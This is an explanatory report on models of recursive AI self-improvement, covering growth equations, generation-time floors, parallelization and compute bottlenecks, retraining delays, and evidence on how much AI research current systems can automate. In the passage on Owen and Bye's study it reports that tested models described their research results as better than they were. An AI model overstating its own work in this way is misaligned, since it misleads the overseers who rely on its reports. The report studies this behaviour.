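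Returns could also recover. Jones sees no reason for research productivity to change smoothly or in only one direction as ideas accumulate. One discovery may open up a series of others, while progress in some fields may stall for decades, as it has with travel time from New York to San Francisco. If AI research is similar, r could cross one several times. The growth rate would peak each time r fell below one and reach a low point each time r rose above one.

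## Acceleration without a singularity

If computing is fixed and r stays above one, the Jones equation always leads to a singularity. Toby Ord and Phil Trammell both disputed this in the summer of 2026. Ord argues that a singularity would also require AI systems to produce their successors in less and less time, with no lower limit. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that only so much research can usefully happen at once, and that raising this limit itself takes research. Both arguments allow for progress far faster than today's.

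### When accelerating growth reaches infinity

Ord starts from a more general equation than Jones's:

dA/dt = f(A)

Here f(A) is the amount added to A per unit of time, and it can depend on A in any way. In the Jones equation with full automation, f(A) is a constant times a power of A.

Climbing from A to a slightly higher level A + dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity:

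t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A0 to ∞

If the integral converges, meaning that it has a finite value, A becomes infinite at time t*. If it diverges, A is finite at every date. (f must also stay above zero, or growth would stop on the way.)

When f is a power of A, the integral converges for every exponent above one, so growth that is faster than exponential always leads to a singularity. This isn't true of every f. If f(A) = A · log A, the growth rate of A is log A, which rises without limit, but the integral diverges. The growth rate of A is also the rate at which log A changes, so log A grows in proportion to itself, which makes log A an exponential and A a double exponential. Unlike the double exponential in the r = 1 case, this one doesn't need a growing stock of computing.

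| f(A) | How A grows | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| A | exponentially | no |
| A · log A | as a double exponential | no |
| A · log A · log(log A) | as a triple exponential | no |
| A · (log A)² | faster than any hyperbola | yes |
| A^1.1 | hyperbolically | yes |

Although the futurist Ray Kurzweil is closely associated with the word "singularity", he preferred A · log A to powers of A above one. Ord recounts that Kurzweil found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge, and thought double-exponential growth was already visible in long-run data.

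This form could plausibly arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the others make more discoveries to build on. If each researcher's productivity is proportional to log A, the group's output is proportional to A · log A.

But the range of such functions is narrow. If ideas get harder to find even slightly faster than this, so that f(A) is A^0.99 · log A, growth eventually becomes slower than exponential. Ord would consider this possibility a minor detail, except that the equation also leaves out the time each round of improvement takes.

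### Generation time

In the equation dA/dt = f(A), better software adds to research effort as soon as someone discovers it. In practice, AI systems first have to test an improvement, often train a new model with it, and start using that model. Ord calls the time one such cycle takes the generation time.

Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also has a generation time, which is the time sound takes to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. These steps are so short that a continuous equation describes the rise in volume well enough.

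AI research has much longer loops. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold (the program that gives it tools and instructions) in seconds, but improving pretraining (the long first stage of training a model) takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

Treating the loop as a series of fixed-length steps removes the singularity. Suppose A starts at 1 and f(A) = A². In the continuous equation, A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If A instead rises by A² once per unit of time, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is double-exponential, but A is finite at every date because only finitely many steps have happened by then and each adds a finite amount.

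The steps need not all take the same time. Let T1, T2, T3 and so on be the successive generation times. Ord proves that A has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- T1 + T2 + T3 + … adds up to a finite number.
- A eventually passes every finite level as the number of generations increases.

The proof has three cases. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many generations happen before any given date, so A is finite on that date. If A never passes some level, even infinitely many generations cannot carry it past that level. If both conditions hold, infinitely many generations happen before a finite date and carry A past every level.

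Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the generations take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies A by 2^A. If the generations instead take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, the sum is one year, and adding 1 to A each generation is enough for a singularity. In the early models of Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec, faster chips shorten the generation time in this way.

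If generation time has any minimum above zero, the sum is infinite. With a minimum of one day, for example, at most 365 generations fit into a year. Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum. The loops that take seconds improve only a small part of an AI system and would probably run out of improvements if everything else stayed the same.

If every generation takes three months but brings a much larger gain than the last, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays the same. A shrinking doubling time therefore means that growth is faster than exponential, but it doesn't mean that a singularity is coming.

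### Adding a delay to the Jones equation

The same problem arises in the Jones equation itself. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an improvement takes a fixed time D to reach the AI researchers. Research effort then depends on the software from a time D earlier, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the latest software.

They prove that any fixed delay removes the singularity, whatever the value of r. With a three-month delay, today's software determines the amount of research effort over the next three months. That effort is finite, so it produces a finite improvement, and the same is true of every later three-month period.

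The threshold r = 1 still matters, however, because when r is above one, A eventually grows as a double exponential, with log A increasing by a factor of r over each delay D. Li and colleagues calculate that with an r of 1.386 and a delay of three months, log A would double about every 6.4 months.

They take that value of r from Chan and colleagues, who use it in a model with no delay. In that model, software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, and within about a year and a half progress is ten times as fast, with efficiency doubling every two weeks. To keep up that pace, a developer whose training runs still took three months would need each new model to be about 100 times as efficient as the one before.

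If the same model starts at the same pace but each improvement takes three months to reach the researchers, efficiency rises only about 50-fold in two years. By then, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as at the start and still accelerating. The delay makes a practical difference long before efficiency approaches infinity in either case.

A three-month delay for every improvement is probably too pessimistic. Chan and colleagues report that frontier training runs can take three months or more, but developers can upgrade an existing model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch. More efficient training would also shorten the runs needed to reach a given level of ability. It is unclear how much these workarounds can reduce the delay. The proof by Li and colleagues does not apply if some improvements take effect instantly, although no real improvement is quite instant.

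### The phases of an explosion

Ord expects a floor on generation time to divide an intelligence explosion into phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed.
2. AI systems take over more of the work. Generation time falls, so the growth rate climbs.
3. Generation time approaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, at machine speed.
4. Room for improvement runs out, and progress levels off.

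A model with a singularity might fit the second phase well and then fail in the third.

This sequence is plausible, but it does not follow from the theorem. The third phase is exponential only if each generation brings the same percentage gain. In the Jones equation with a fixed delay, that happens when r is exactly one. If r stayed above one, the percentage gains would keep growing, and A would follow a double exponential until it neared some limit. If each generation added only a fixed amount, A would grow linearly.

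### How much research can happen at once

In the Jones equation, each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same factor, however much effort there already is. A large enough research team could therefore achieve any amount of progress in any length of time, however short.

Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools. The engineers would have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once, but someone would have to build it first.

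Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model. This is whatever lets researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on one project, are an example. At any time, this technology sets a ceiling on useful research effort, so the equation uses the available effort or the ceiling, whichever is smaller.

AI research has at least two constraints of this kind. Experiments and training runs include calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not make each one finish sooner. A million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. They also could not try every possible setting of a model's parameters at once. A model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings,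 and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that could store them all.

What happens after full automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell describes three cases:

- The ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort. The standard result then holds, and progress explodes if r is above one.
- It rises more slowly than research effort, but fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research. Progress still explodes, but later.
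- It rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

In a simplified version, the ceiling limits research from the start and is proportional to A^p. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λp − β), so progress accelerates only if p is greater than 1/r. The table uses the earlier example, in which r is 1.2, λ is 0.6 and software efficiency initially doubles every year.

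| How the ceiling rises | Result |
|---|---|
| in proportion to A | singularity after 14.4 years |
| as A^0.9 | singularity after 36 years |
| as A^0.83 | steady exponential growth |
| as A^0.5 | growth slows down |

In this model, r still has to be above one for progress to accelerate, but that is no longer enough. Past data may not distinguish this model from one in which it is enough. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually held back progress more than this ceiling did. If so, historical estimates of r are little help in predicting what happens once researchers are abundant.

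Automation could also raise the ceiling a great deal in one step, because copies of an AI system can share code and experiment records without years of training. But the copies also share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. The ceiling matters less if AI researchers mainly become more able rather than more numerous. Trammell still expects automation to produce a technological explosion, but considers the usual evidence for one incomplete, especially on timing.

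Hardly anyone has studied how fast the ceiling rises, but Trammell proposes an experiment. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measure their progress over a fixed period. At some group size, additional agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise that size. Historical data tend to mix the limits of parallel work with the growing difficulty of the problem, and the experiment could help separate them because the period is fixed.

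The results might not carry over to the largest models. Small models train quickly, so agents can run many rounds of tests in a short time. With frontier models, each result takes much longer, and adding agents can't eliminate the wait. Steps that must happen in order therefore set a minimum generation time. In the software-only case, developers can't use faster chips to shorten those steps, so they have to find methods that need fewer of them.

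### Does the difference matter in practice?

No one expects infinite efficiency, so the practical question is how far growth with a floor on generation time falls behind growth without one. Suppose each generation of AI systems doubles software efficiency, the first generation takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a floor, the generation times add up to ten years, so there is a singularity after ten years.

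| Rise in software efficiency | No floor | Floor of 1 month | Floor of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 6.5 years | 6.5 years | 6.7 years |
| 1 million times | 8.8 years | 8.8 years | 11.7 years |
| 1 billion times | 9.6 years | 9.7 years | 16.7 years |
| 1 trillion times | 9.9 years | 10.5 years | 21.7 years |
| infinite | 10 years | never | never |

With a one-month floor, the path is identical to the singular one until efficiency has risen about 17-million-fold, so the floor would make no difference if software could improve only a millionfold in total. It would delay a trillionfold gain by eight months, while a six-month floor would delay the same gain by almost twelve years.

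The floor's height therefore matters much more than its existence. Ord's theorem rules out a singularity in both cases, but only the higher floor would give society much more time to adapt.

Ord thinks AI systems improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, according to a summary of his July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. The theorem alone does not support that conclusion, because it allows very fast growth.

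### What a finite record can show

Ord gives the example of a measure of AI ability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would rise about 1,300-fold in the first year but never reach a singularity. Someone who had only seen the Jones equation might conclude from those three months that growth was hyperbolic.

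In hyperbolic growth with constant exponents, by contrast, 1 divided by the growth rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. A growth rate that doubled from 10% to 20% in one month would become infinite a month later. With perfect data, three months would be enough to tell the two curves apart, but real measurements of AI ability are much too noisy for that.

Better data would not completely solve the problem, because the convergence condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity. Any finite stretch of progress adds only a finite amount to the integral. Two functions could match exactly until A had risen a millionfold and then differ, so that only one leads to a singularity. Weak returns over some stretch do not rule out a singularity either, since stronger returns later could still produce one.

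Returns can stay above the threshold forever without producing a singularity. When f(A) is A · log A, the elasticity of annual progress with respect to A is 1 + 1/log A, which is always above one but approaches one as A grows. When A is about 22,000, the elasticity is 1.1, the same as in the example with r = 1.2. Measuring the elasticity at that point would not distinguish the two cases, although only the example with r = 1.2 has a singularity.

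Tadepalli's definition of an intelligence explosion excludes A · log A, even though growth in that case accelerates forever. Under the definition, each 1% rise in A must raise the growth rate by at least some fixed percentage, however large A becomes. With A · log A, the effect of each 1% rise shrinks towards zero. In Tadepalli's own model, which uses powers of A, everything that meets the definition also has a singularity.

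Measurements can show whether progress is accelerating now. For example, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that Anthropic would meet their condition for self-sustaining acceleration if replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 raised research productivity by 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual gain is smaller, but they think the effect of better models on research is probably growing.

Acceleration can take a long time to detect. Li and colleagues consider an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it arrives and knows the initial pace and how strong any acceleration would be. If r is 1.386 and each improvement doubles software efficiency, the observer needs roughly eight or nine improvements to tell acceleration from steady growth with a 5% error rate. By then, about 90% of the expected time to the singularity has passed. If each improvement raises efficiency by only 1%, the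 observer needs around 130 improvements, but only about 40% of the expected time has passed.

Whether progress is accelerating can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Elo ratings in chess are logarithms of a player's underlying strength, so the same progress can be linear in Elo and exponential in strength. Similarly, the logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential. Taking logarithms doesn't remove a singularity, because if A becomes infinite, so does its logarithm.

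Ord treats an elasticity above one as limited evidence that an explosion is under way. It also matters how the elasticity is changing and how much further generation time can fall. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

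## The software-only case and what could block it

In the software-only case, better algorithms let a fixed stock of chips run more or better AI researchers, who then look for further improvements.

Forethought illustrates the loop with an imaginary data centre that can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last (an r of about 1.7), each takes 75% as long as the one before, and the model reaches a singularity after eight months. If every doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last (an r of about 0.6), the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows.

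A real data centre would start with far more than one researcher, because training a frontier model takes much more computation than running a copy of it. Chan and colleagues base their estimate of the AI workforce on how much text a developer can generate. OpenAI's chips can produce roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with tenfold uncertainty in each direction.

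The first AI systems to match human experts might be much more expensive to run than today's systems. Forethought notes that if these systems had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's work, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. The loop would then start with a workforce no larger than the one companies already employ.

### Why software can improve faster than hardware

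A developer can install better software on every chip it already owns, whereas better chips add capacity only as the developer installs them. Suppose a developer replaces a fifth of its original chips each year with chips that are twice as good. Its total capacity rises by 20% in the first year and doubles after five years. Software that is twice as efficient doubles capacity as soon as the developer switches to it.

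AI research is also easier to automate than most work. Chan and colleagues point out that it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and that AI companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do it. Chip research shares some of these advantages, but someone still has to manufacture the chips.

Chan and colleagues estimate that, at full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

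### Which software gains count

Lower running costs add researchers directly, as the equation E = c · A assumes.

With more efficient training, a developer can train an equally good model with less computation or a better model with the same computation. Forethought cites GPT-3.5 Turbo as a model that mostly lowered costs and GPT-4 as one that mostly raised ability. Developers tend to be more excited about the second kind of model, which gives them better AI researchers rather than more of them.

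To keep the equation simple, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, but they call this assumption potentially questionable. Figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues allow a rough check. They suggest modelling AI labour as

AI labour = K · C^γ

where K is the computing that runs the AI researchers and C is a measure of their capability. Existing estimates put γ (gamma) between 0.15 and 0.3, and imply that a 1% gain in training efficiency raises C by about 6.5%. Multiplying these gives a gain in AI labour of about 1% to 2%. Doubling training efficiency would then be worth two to four times as many researchers, so the assumption may be too cautious. But the estimate of γ is out of date and combines studies of different tasks and different generations of models.

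New abilities also let AI systems do tasks that no number of weaker copies could do. Tadepalli objects that the standard model treats quantity as a substitute for quality. That model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

### Experiments need computing

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI devoted only 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. In the software-only case, better software keeps adding automated researchers, but they must all share the same chips for their experiments.

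Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu model this problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They replace research effort in the Jones equation with a combination, F, of research labour and computing for experiments:

growth rate of A = θ · F^λ · A^(−β)

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing. If the elasticity is above one, AI labour can make up for the shortage of computing, and the condition for an explosion is still r > 1. If it is exactly one, r has to be higher, for example above 2 when labour and computing have equal weight. If it is below one, the fixed stock of computing puts a ceiling on F. Progress could then keep accelerating only if improvements got easier to find as software advanced (a negative β). In that case a fixed team of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly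 implausible.

The table shows how high r must be for progress to accelerate at different stages, assuming equal weights on labour and computing at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | At the start | With 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 11 | 101 | 10,001 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.01 |

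How far below one the elasticity is makes a big difference. At 0.5, the bottleneck would stop almost any acceleration before research labour had grown tenfold. At 0.9, it would also eventually stop acceleration, but it would take effect so slowly that other limits might matter first.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how four AI companies responded to changing prices. The elasticity is higher the more computing per employee a company buys when computing gets cheaper relative to wages. The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023.

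They ran the analysis in two ways and got opposite answers:

- **Total research computing.** The estimated elasticity is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.68 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. Labour and computing are then good substitutes, and an explosion is possible.
- **Experiments near the size of the largest models.** Here the input is research computing divided by the computing needed to train a frontier model. The estimate is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.30. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but zero is well within the margin of error. Labour and experiments would then be like left and right shoes, and an explosion would be blocked.

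The answers differ because the price of a unit of computing fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. Companies kept spending heavily on computing as it got cheaper, which suggests they could use it in place of people. But they also spent more on it as frontier experiments got more expensive, which suggests people could not replace the experiments.

Whitfill and Wu lean towards the second version. They argue that if the first were right, accounting for the size of frontier models should not change the result, but it does. They don't put much weight on the estimate, though. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was the same multiple of training computing at every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, which makes it very hard to learn how companies trade off experiments against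 staff. The wage data are also patchy, and much of staff pay is in shares.

Forethought's main reply to the computing objection is that better software also reduces the computing power an experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. This helps if researchers need a certain number of experiments of a fixed size. It doesn't help in Whitfill and Wu's second version, because the same software also makes the best models more powerful, so an experiment close to the new frontier takes as many chips as before.

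Researchers could instead run small experiments and extrapolate. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, learning to extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the size gives only a one-time thousandfold increase in the number of useful experiments. To keep progress accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn about large models from ever smaller ones. Nobody knows whether they could, though Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve extrapolation. They also warn that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at much larger scales.

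AI researchers could also waste less computing. Forethought expects them to catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose more informative experiments and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. They might also shift to prompting, scaffolds and fine-tuning (brief additional training), which need less computing. But Forethought concedes that past researchers may have benefited from easy discoveries each time computing reached a new scale, and those discoveries would stop with a fixed stock of chips. Forethought roughly halves its estimate of r to allow for the fixed stock.

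This is the most serious objection to a software-only singularity, and existing data cannot settle it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could test it directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. Using AI labour instead of people would make the test cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both.

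### Tasks that AI systems cannot do

The standard model assumes that AI systems do all the research. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. Better software raises both efficiency (the work AI systems do per unit of computing) and capability (the share of tasks they can do), while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed.

The tasks are complements, so more work on some cannot fully make up for too little on others. The table gives research output as a multiple of what the human researchers would produce alone, using Tadepalli's formula with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks.

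| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 |

Large gains in output require both automating a large share of tasks and having much more AI labour than human labour. If AI systems can do only half the tasks, output can never exceed four times its original level, however efficient they become. If AI labour is only ten times human labour, raising the automated share from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing to output, because the same amount of AI work has to cover more tasks.

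Two limits explain the pattern. If L is human labour, X is AI labour and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, research output cannot exceed either

L + X

or

L / (human-only share)^(1/(1−σ))

Only greater efficiency can raise the first limit indefinitely, and only greater capability can raise the second. Tadepalli assumes that efficiency grows as A^η and that the human-only share shrinks as A^(−μ). Progress then keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

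- **Efficiency:** λη > β
- **Capability:** λμ > (1 − σ)β

When η is one, the efficiency condition is the usual threshold, r > 1. The capability condition requires each doubling of total past research to shrink the human-only share enough to more than double the second limit. With Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61, the share has to fall by more than 24% with each doubling of research. If tasks could not substitute for each other at all, it would have to fall by more than half.

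In Tadepalli's model, an explosion does not require full automation. People always do some of the research, but their share can shrink fast enough that it never stops the acceleration. In the model's calibration, efficiency is more likely than capability to fall short.

However, the share of tasks that only people can do might stop shrinking. If it stayed at 5% forever, there would be no singularity. But with an elasticity of 0.5, research output could still rise to 400 times its original level, so progress could speed up greatly before the bottleneck ended the acceleration.

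In Tadepalli's model, all computing goes to running AI researchers and none to experiments, so progress could meet both conditions and still run into the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu describe. The model may also understate how much AI systems with better judgment than any person could contribute, because it would count superhuman skill at choosing research directions only as greater efficiency on one task.

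### Training a new system takes time

If every improvement takes some fixed time to reach the AI researchers, there is no singularity (see the previous section). But developers may be able to shorten this delay. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow progress if they did so.

Forethought's rough central estimate is that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to λ − β = 0.2. With retraining, training also has to take half as long for the whole cycle to become twice as fast. The developer can use one further doubling of training efficiency to finish training sooner instead of training a better model. Under this estimate, the pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration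 takes about 20% longer.

By this reasoning, retraining always adds one to the number of software doublings needed for the pace of progress to double. It can't turn an acceleration into a slowdown, but it matters more when the acceleration is very fast. If the pace would otherwise have doubled with every doubling of software, it now doubles with every two.

Forethought also built a simple spreadsheet model in which half of the computing power goes to research and half to continually training the AI system. The table shows how many months pass between full automation and the singularity.

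| Software doublings before the pace doubles, without retraining | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Here retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long, an increase of much more than 20%. The simpler calculation assumes that developers gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up before full automation, whereas in the spreadsheet, automation arrives while training runs are still long. Retraining would therefore be a bigger obstacle if full automation came suddenly.

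Both calculations assume that training times can keep shrinking towards zero. The spreadsheet also assumes that each improvement in training methods can be added to an existing system, but a new architecture might require starting from scratch, which would take longer.

Retraining seems more likely to delay a software explosion than to prevent one, because companies choose how long to train and have reason to finish early when a model would soon be out of date. The evidence is mostly theoretical, and Forethought describes its analysis as a rough note.

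### Data could limit what AI learns

AI systems also need training data, and better algorithms do not automatically increase the supply. Chan and colleagues report that, on current trends, there will not be enough new internet text after 2028 to sustain even today's pace of progress. People may also struggle to produce useful examples for systems that outperform them.

Developers have partly got around this in mathematics and programming, where a system can generate its own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. Much of AI research allows the same approach, since an AI system can change a training program and measure the result. In biology, feedback often depends on slow, expensive laboratory work.

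A Forethought author looked for data bottlenecks that would stop an explosion from accelerating and ended up sceptical that any would. The author considers the objection that AI systems would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. But the software loop needs only the abilities useful for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest that algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness in the wider economy did not. A shortage of data on other kinds of work would limit an explosion's effects more than the explosion itself.

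### How much AI research can AI systems do now?

AI systems already do most of the programming at leading AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI, the share of its research computing used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. The Decoder, a news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, given only a fairly vague prompt.

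Inventing new methods is much harder for AI models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test of whether they can make a discovery comparable to one from a recent human paper. The human paper introduced a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models tested had never encountered the technique and had thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also made their results sound better than they were in their reports.

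Models do far better at improving a score by adjusting known methods. Prime Intellect, an AI company, asked agents to train the small language model NanoGPT in as few steps as possible. Claude Fable 5 cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 in under nine days, which closed 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, and the changes that worked resembled ones already in the literature.

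Agents show the same weakness in open-ended projects. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies where agents worked on questions from unpublished research. The agents managed the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both of the resulting papers. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing, responded unimaginatively to problems in the research design and had trouble abandoning approaches that weren't working.

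More recent models still fall short on other tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on work that Epoch AI's staff do, including planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research challenges in which agents had 12 hours to design and run their own experiments. All five models tested fell below the target.

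Full automation of AI research is therefore still some way off, but may not be many years away. Chan and colleagues extrapolate from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that trend continues, by the middle of 2028 AI systems will be able to carry out research projects that take people several months. The extrapolation is weaker evidence about whether these systems will have good ideas, because it is based on tasks with clear measures of success.

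Partial automation could be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but probably isn't yet. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that since coding agents appeared, each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has raised research productivity by about 9%. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration requires 15%.

These estimates depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the available evidence as patchy and almost entirely voluntary. Anthropic has divided its research and development into 378 types of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but Tadepalli notes that it has published only the totals. Epoch AI has published a list of more than sixty AI research tasks, with its own ratings from 0 to 5. Repeating such ratings over time would show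 whether the human-only share is shrinking as fast as Tadepalli's model requires.

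## Estimates of the returns to software research, and how much depends on them

Researchers have estimated r for chess programs, image classifiers, language models and several other kinds of software. Tadepalli compares the published figures and finds central estimates between about 0.8 and 4. Most are above one, but most of the uncertainty ranges include one.

### Estimating r from two growth rates

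On a steady growth path, r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, so one can calculate it without knowing λ or β. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI software grows at a rate of 0.92 a year (a factor of 2.5) and the staff of leading AI companies at 0.86 a year (a factor of 2.4), which gives a ratio of 1.07.

This ratio equals r exactly only when efficiency grows at a constant rate. If the growth rate of A is itself rising by a proportion x each year, the Jones equation adds a term:

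r = growth rate of A / growth rate of E + x / (β × growth rate of E)

Suppose β is 0.5. Tadepalli's two rates would then imply an r of 1.19 instead of 1.07 if efficiency growth were speeding up by 5% a year, and 0.95 if it were slowing down by 5% a year. Existing measurements of AI efficiency are far too rough to detect a change that small.

### Chess programs and other software

The best data come from chess. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test each proposed change and record how much it improves the program's rating. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have improved play by the same amount. They measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran. Their estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a one in eight chance that r is above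 one.

Testing a chess program takes both a developer's idea and computing power, so the estimate of 0.83 applies when both grow. If computing power stayed fixed, the figure could be lower, at least for chess.

For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate of efficiency, which they compared with the number of authors publishing relevant work. Their median estimates were about 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best solution under linear constraints), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that check whether a logical formula can be true. With one data point per field, they had to start from broad assumptions about the likely values and could not check how well the model fitted. Epoch AI, which summarised the work, gives more weight to the chess estimate and finds none of the four medians significantly above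 one.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made similar estimates in 2025, using published papers to measure research effort. Tadepalli reports their central values as 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The language model estimate has a range of 1.07 to 3.21, one of the few ranges entirely above one.

### From past data to automated research

Two papers from Forethought also start from the vision estimate. The earlier one, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, raises it to a best guess of 1 to 4 because measures of training efficiency miss new abilities and many improvements that developers make after pretraining. Forethought then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world in which the amount of computing power is fixed.

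Davidson and Thomas Houlden made these adjustments explicit in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They define a doubling of software as any improvement that is as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers.

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable systems (× 2) | 2.8 |
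| Developers also improve models after pretraining (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get easy discoveries from larger hardware (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of how long training efficiency took to double on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 9 months. OpenAI held the level of ability fixed and found a doubling time of 16 months. Forethought attributes the difference to discoveries that depended on larger hardware.

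The two reductions for fixed computing lower r from 4 to 1.7. This roughly matches the paper's own model, which gives research labour and computing equal weight. In that model, freezing computing would halve r if both had been growing at the same rate.

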